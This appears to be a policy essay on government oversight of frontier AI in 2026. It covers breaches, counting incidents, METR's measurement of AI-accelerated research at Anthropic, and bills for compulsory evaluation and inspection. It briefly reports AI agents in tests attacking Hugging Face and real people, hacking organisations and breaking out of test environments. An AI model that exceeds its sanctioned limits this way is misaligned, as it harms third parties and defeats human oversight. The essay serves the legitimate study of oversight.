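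In November 2025 hackers obtained names, email addresses and other details of OpenAI users through Mixpanel, which analysed OpenAI's web traffic (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025)). In 2026 an attack through TanStack, a widely used piece of software, reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. The Mixpanel breach affected far more people than Ding's theft did, but the stolen data would have been of little use to a rival building a frontier model.

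Some companies complain that rivals copy their models through distillation, which requires no break-in. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can see its own account records, so its evidence may be good, but outsiders cannot check it and the company has a commercial interest in the complaint. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the rivals' models.

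### Counting incidents

Public databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which combines two databases, as Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports. The increase of 55 per cent could reflect more harm, more reporting or both:

recorded incidents = incidents that happened × share that someone recorded

If 1,000 incidents happened in each year, the databases recorded 23 per cent of them in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, and the whole increase in recorded incidents came from better reporting. If the recorded share instead doubled, the true number of incidents fell by 22 per cent. Wider use of AI complicates the comparison further, because the number of incidents can rise even as the risk per use falls.

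The databases also give very different events the same weight. Harmful speech, deepfake impersonation and consumer fraud were among the most commonly reported harms in 2025, so the totals are a poor measure of whether agents are becoming harder to control.

Even a single event is hard to count. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents and some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). AISI's case could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Officials also need to know how many tests took place to work out how often incidents occur. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's 122 runs, but a rate for OpenAI's 80 or more incidents cannot be calculated without the number of tests.

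Aviation offers a better model for learning from incidents. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly survived the same mistake and warned its company, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, controllers and others to report near misses. NASA removes names before sharing its findings, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

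Anonymity would be harder to guarantee in AI, because so few companies train frontier models that the details of an unusual test could identify the company involved. A government could keep the full report secret and warn other developers and testers only about the type of failure. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would have justified such a warning almost three weeks before AISI's agents began acting against real people.

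## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research inside a company

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. AI companies also use internal models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If this speeds up research, a government that forecasts from past trends will have less time than it expects.

Suppose officials calculate that, at the old pace of progress, AI models will acquire some dangerous ability in 24 months. If progress is twice as fast, officials have 12 months. If the pace doubles again after the first six months, they have nine. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

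Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Faster progress eventually raises public test scores, but outsiders see this only after a company releases the model, and the scores don't show why progress sped up.

### Turning many benchmarks into one scale

Analysts who want to know whether progress is accelerating need a measure that lasts for years. A single benchmark rarely does, because models soon get nearly every question right. Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a version of the method behind CAISI's gap estimates:

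expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Unlike CAISI's formula, this one includes a steepness, s, for each benchmark, which represents how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Once analysts have fitted the formula to the known scores, they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used. The scale gives 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

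Analysts plot the best score at each date and fit a straight line. If a line with a bend fits clearly better, they read the bend as a change of pace:

acceleration = points gained per year after the bend ÷ points gained per year before it

If a record rose by 8 points a year and then by 15, its rate of increase would have grown about 1.9-fold. Epoch AI found an acceleration of that size starting in April 2024. The index can't be used to identify the cause, but the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so new training methods are a likelier cause than AI doing its own research.

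The ratio also depends on the assumption that a point represents equal progress at every level, which nobody can verify. Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. That margin is narrower than the range for Gemini 3 Pro, so analysts need scores from several models to establish a bend.

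High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR called its access to the company's data "unprecedented", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included:

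- benchmark scores for internal models
- measures of progress in the main stages of training, and the compute each stage used
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform

METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees and looked at figures on headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical specialist, a government could do the same for about $185,000, so money is a much smaller obstacle than access.

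Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

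### How METR reached its estimate

The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated internal models from the day most employees could use them, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
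|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with internal models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Adding internal models to the public ones raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. It also weakens one sceptical argument. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

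The figure of 1.4 is the strongest reason for caution. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only a correction and 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. METR's other explanation, that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, would not make 1.9 an exaggeration. On the other hand, METR's baseline begins almost exactly at the bend Epoch found in April 2024, so METR was comparing recent progress with a period that was already fast.

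METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. Progress on messier work may be slower. News reports simplified the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

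Readers can't check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed. According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other developers progress faster. The removed material listed in Bot Mutiny includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

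METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Access to the evidence would have let other specialists test METR's interpretation, though it would not have settled the matter. The missing details about bottlenecks matter most for a government's planning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check that finding without them.

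METR published a week after its fieldwork ended, which is quick for such an investigation, but the acceleration it described had begun about a year earlier. Some delay is unavoidable because analysts need months of scores to distinguish a change in the trend from one unusually good model. Detecting the acceleration from public data would have taken longer. According to IFP, Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

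### Faster work and faster progress

Employees can work much faster without the company's models improving much faster. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share made faster ÷ its speed-up)

If AI makes half the work ten times as fast and the other half does not change, the whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast.

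Anthropic reported that its staff and other contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good as before and no more verbose. That is doubtful because AI can easily write long programs, and Kwa acknowledges that colleagues disagree.

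Asking employees is not much more reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The survey's sample and wording were flawed, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The company had also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In its own larger survey, METR (2026) asked specifically how much AI had increased the value of people's work. This differs from speed, since a programmer who uses AI to build a tool that nobody needs works faster without producing much value.

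Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to ask how much faster researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If they used to provide half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast.
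2. Researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it.
3. Researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimated a speed-up of about ten for researchers' labour, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's employees have informally reported about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because people estimate such speed-ups poorly.

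Others convert productivity gains into overall progress very differently. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the requirement at about fivefold. If METR's estimate and the employees' 12-fold figure are both roughly right, Anthropic's conversion was far too cautious. A government that collected only staff surveys could therefore receive accurate answers and still badly misjudge the pace of progress.

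### Can AI choose the experiments?

AI's growing skill at choosing experiments could change these calculations. Researchers cannot run every experiment they think of, so choosing well saves computing power as well as time. Evaluators could test this skill separately by having each model design experiments and draw conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model so that differences in programming ability do not determine the result.

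Suppose a model in such a test matched the best human experts' results using half as much computing power for experiments. In Cotra's second step, this would have the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. Algorithms would then improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, even if nobody worked any faster.

IFP considers the evidence on research judgement less clear than that on programming, though it finds signs of fast improvement. It cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. The comparison is very small, with one project and two people, and it cannot reproduce a decision to spend a year on one approach to training.

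Tests of public models are becoming less informative about the abilities most relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe or expect two things:

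- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

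The public wording was a defensible description of the central estimate, but it did not show how close the company was to a limit of exactly two. Officials who read only that version could reasonably have concluded that they had plenty of time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

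In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the threshold.

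A threshold that counts expectations can give earlier warning than one that requires proof, but it leaves the company to judge its own forecasts. The August and November statements both depended on numbers that outsiders could not see.

### Which numbers to collect

IFP wants frontier companies to disclose much more about automated research. These are some of the most useful measures on its list, with the main difficulty in interpreting each:

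| Measure | What it could reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated to AI, and how often people review them | How much of the research AI does, and how closely people supervise it | Companies may define a task or a review differently |
| Compute by use, including experiments that AI designed | Whether a company is moving chips from customers to its own research | One training run can serve both research and a future product |
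| Test scores of internal and released models | How much ability public tests miss | Both need the same tests and the same computing budget |
| Number of research staff, and their use of AI | Whether output is growing faster than the workforce | Companies can hire people and adopt AI at the same time |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

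That share is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the old workload instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's higher estimate makes sense only if AI also speeds up work that people lead. The share is more useful for tracking how much control people are handing over, as long as Anthropic keeps the same definition of leading.

Compute allocation is a good test of how far voluntary disclosure can go. Anthropic chose this measure itself and publishes it, but withdrew the part of METR's work that would have checked one aspect of it. The company plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside its offices to monitor such figures. Their work will be more credible if Anthropic cannot drop a check halfway through.

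Measuring the gap between internal and released models should have priority because the gap affects every other public indicator. Suppose a company always uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. At the old pace, outsiders are three months of progress behind. If the pace doubles, the same delay hides what used to be six months of progress. Some models are never released. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report referred to two internal models. A government that knew only the release dates of public models could not estimate this gap.

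### The case for secrecy

Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this information private. If they published which training methods had produced the largest gains, rivals, including foreign ones, could copy them, which could speed up the race that worries governments. Companies might also stop inviting investigators if each visit exposed their methods. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

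Commercial sensitivity is a much stronger argument against publishing methods than against publishing totals. A rival can make little use of knowing that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but could learn a lot from an estimate of what each change in training contributed. IFP argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical trends already. It thinks the public interest in what each company is automating outweighs commercial sensitivity, though it accepts that the newest breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication. It does not recommend a legal duty to disclose these research measures, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management.

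Companies can also show sensitive findings to officials without publishing them. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, and CAISI's evaluators already test some models in classified settings. IFP suggests placing CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects and internal use in real time. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

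Confidential sharing would answer the objection about rivals, as long as the government can keep the material secure, but the public could not check officials' conclusions. A government could reduce that problem by giving the same evidence to two separate teams and publishing both estimates of the pace, along with any disagreement about the cause. Since METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret the data, one confidential briefing from the company would be a weak basis for policy.

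## Proposals of 2026 for compulsory access to information

METR's study depended on Anthropic's consent. Under voluntary access, the developer chooses which models outsiders see, when they see them and what they may publish. A developer that signs no agreement need not show them anything. Meta was not one of the five developers with CAISI testing agreements in May 2026, although one of its systems was among those that had hacked other organisations during tests.

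In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress would have to legislate to make every company accept them. He wrote this in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, the American Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require a shutdown mechanism, so he had reason to stress the awkwardness. If this account is right, officials can halt a model under a law written for another purpose, although no federal statute gives them a standing right to examine it first.

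Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Under their proposal, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three more detailed proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ most over who does the examining:

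| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revision of a bill from July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
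| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

**The FRONTIER Act** grew out of a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would require developers to provide safety frameworks, a transparency report with each new model, and incident reports. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including one the company used only internally.

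The examiners would work for private organisations licensed by the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which covers the June draft, defended this choice by arguing that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could certainly hire faster than CAISI. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version as a "visibility bill at heart", and that still seems a fair description of the revision. Without binding federal standards, a verifier can check whether a company has kept its own promises but cannot hold it to a common minimum.

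In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, called the July version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that this version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission was serious because, with a protected route to the government, an OpenAI employee could have reported the breach of 5 July even if managers did not.

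**The MONITOR Act** would go further by requiring a licence. A developer would need approval before selling an advanced model, so it could not keep the model from the examiners. But a requirement that applies at release would not by itself have covered the internal prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It also differs from what Schiff praised in September, because verifiers could examine a model before release without being present while the company develops it.

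**The SAFE AI Act** would give the government the closest view because its evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. They might still have missed the prototype if "deployment" did not include running a model in a cyber test. The sponsors' November outline also included safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

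The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce with existing measurements. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, was too uncertain to show whether the company would have broken a legal limit of twice the earlier rate. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to check.

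The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower bill co-led by Rep. George Whitesides, deals only with measurement. It would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop later models by themselves, according to his office.

### How soon any of this could start

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months (2^(18 ÷ 4.7)).

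A January date is optimistic because the present Congress ends on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had not left the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but President Trump can still veto a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

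Writing the detailed rules can take longer than passing the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Defining the most important terms in the bill would avoid some of this delay, but might write a poor definition into law.

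### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. Its main proposal was a compulsory CAISI evaluation before each release, but CAISI could not block the model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Apparently commenting on this plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. On its present budget, the centre would probably miss deadlines whenever several companies released models at once. A government could therefore weaken the law without repealing anything, by keeping that budget small.

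By September OpenAI was also backing a measure to make independent audits compulsory, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. As a concession to companies, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting at frontier developers.

Anthropic circulated its own draft privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms:

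- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models periodically.
- Companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
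- That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Despite the 72-hour deadline, evaluators who found a danger in the second week of a six-week assessment could legally wait more than four weeks before reporting it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department's use of export law supports that argument. Under the draft, officials would have to prove the imminent risk in court, and Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

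Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" which it had openly advocated since June. The Next Web reported that the company also promised to rewrite the part overriding state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". Neither answer addresses the high bar for blocking a model. A high bar is easier to defend for shutting down a product than for requiring a company to share information, because a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

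### Britain puts international principles first

Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before passing its own law. It will pursue the agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office calls the "Manchester Compact", through the G20. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Companies hold most of the information about risks and incidents, but governments hold some too, as AISI's accident in July showed.

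A committee of MPs called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, later indicated that international principles should come first. A practical argument for this order is that most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could threaten to delay its products in Britain. Shared principles would make that threat less effective, especially if the United States accepted them.

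G20 declarations do not bind companies, so even if the compact succeeded, AISI would have no right to demand access to a model until Parliament granted it. The European Union legislated without waiting for other countries, and its AI Office can now request access that AISI has to negotiate. Britain could draft a bill while pursuing the compact, and the bill would give its diplomats a working example to offer other countries.

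### The administration's case for cooperation

President Trump's executive order of June relies on voluntary reviews, and speed is a good argument for this approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House task force on AI, announced in October, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. No law could have produced that in under three months. Cooperative companies may also reveal more than reluctant ones, because they can explain results that evaluators do not understand. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the statute lists.

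Trahan and Obernolte accepted part of this argument. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they called the voluntary 30-day review an important step but also wanted a national law. The review and a law can coexist, since companies can offer more than the law requires.

The present arrangement is also less voluntary than it looks, because companies that have seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models have a strong reason to agree to its requests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, much of the dispute is about whether Congress should define the government's powers and their limits in law or leave officials to improvise them.

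### Would compulsion do more harm than good?

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in the June draft, which carried a penalty of $1 million per violation. These costs are small for companies that can afford frontier training runs. Even if the law had covered all of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not make public, failing to report them would have cost it about $53 million.

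The delay caused by reviews is a better objection. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, a 30-day review before every release would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the American lead. But the lead would shrink only once, because a company can develop its next model while officials examine the last one. This reply is weaker for the SAFE AI Act, because tests before internal deployment could delay the research itself. Those tests would need to be quick or limited to the most capable systems.

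Every additional reader of a company's secrets increases the chance of a leak. The June draft would have let state attorneys general receive all the non-public information from audits, which could have spread it across dozens of offices. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and exempts confidential business information from public-records requests. Private verifiers are not federal employees, so they would need equivalent duties of confidentiality. Examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises would be safer still, because the government would not have to build a store of secrets that foreign spies could attack. Resident evaluators could work this way, which gives them an advantage over written reports.

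Officials with a right to enter AI companies could use it to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. This fear has a recent basis. In March 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its technology (Axios, 2026). It did so without any of the proposed laws, and blocking them would not remove the powers it already has. Congress could reduce the danger by setting written criteria for inspections and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Trahan's office gave a related reason for sharing enforcement with the states, saying that the federal government should not be a "single point of failure". Involving the states protects against political misuse but increases the risk of leaks. A sensible compromise would give them the findings without the underlying technical data.

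Examiners may also come to depend on the companies they watch. Anthropic's draft bars payment that depends on results, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers. Government staff would not depend on the company for payment, but they would still rely on its engineers to find and explain the evidence.

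The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site, and operators must give them an office and immediate access. A similar arrangement for AI, with two technical specialists at each of the six developers on the White House task force, would cost $4.2 million a year at $350,000 per specialist, more than a quarter of CAISI's budget. With access to internal alerts, the specialists could have learned of OpenAI's breach in time to stop the tests before the attack. But inspectors can miss serious problems even when they work on site. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, damage that had developed over years while inspectors were there. GAO later concluded that the commission's inspections had given it inaccurate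 and incomplete information. Inspectors at an AI company could also overlook the importance of an alert, as OpenAI's managers did. They would have fewer established standards to check against than nuclear inspectors, who can compare a plant with its licence.

Better information could also speed up a race. Officials who learned that a domestic company was close to automating its research might push it to go faster before China caught up, and a leak could lead China to do the same. Accurate information had this effect when the United States discovered the Soviet bomb. But Congress also funded a race with Japan in the 1980s because of an exaggerated threat. Keeping a government ignorant therefore does not prevent a race, and it makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because neither side can tell whether the other is complying.
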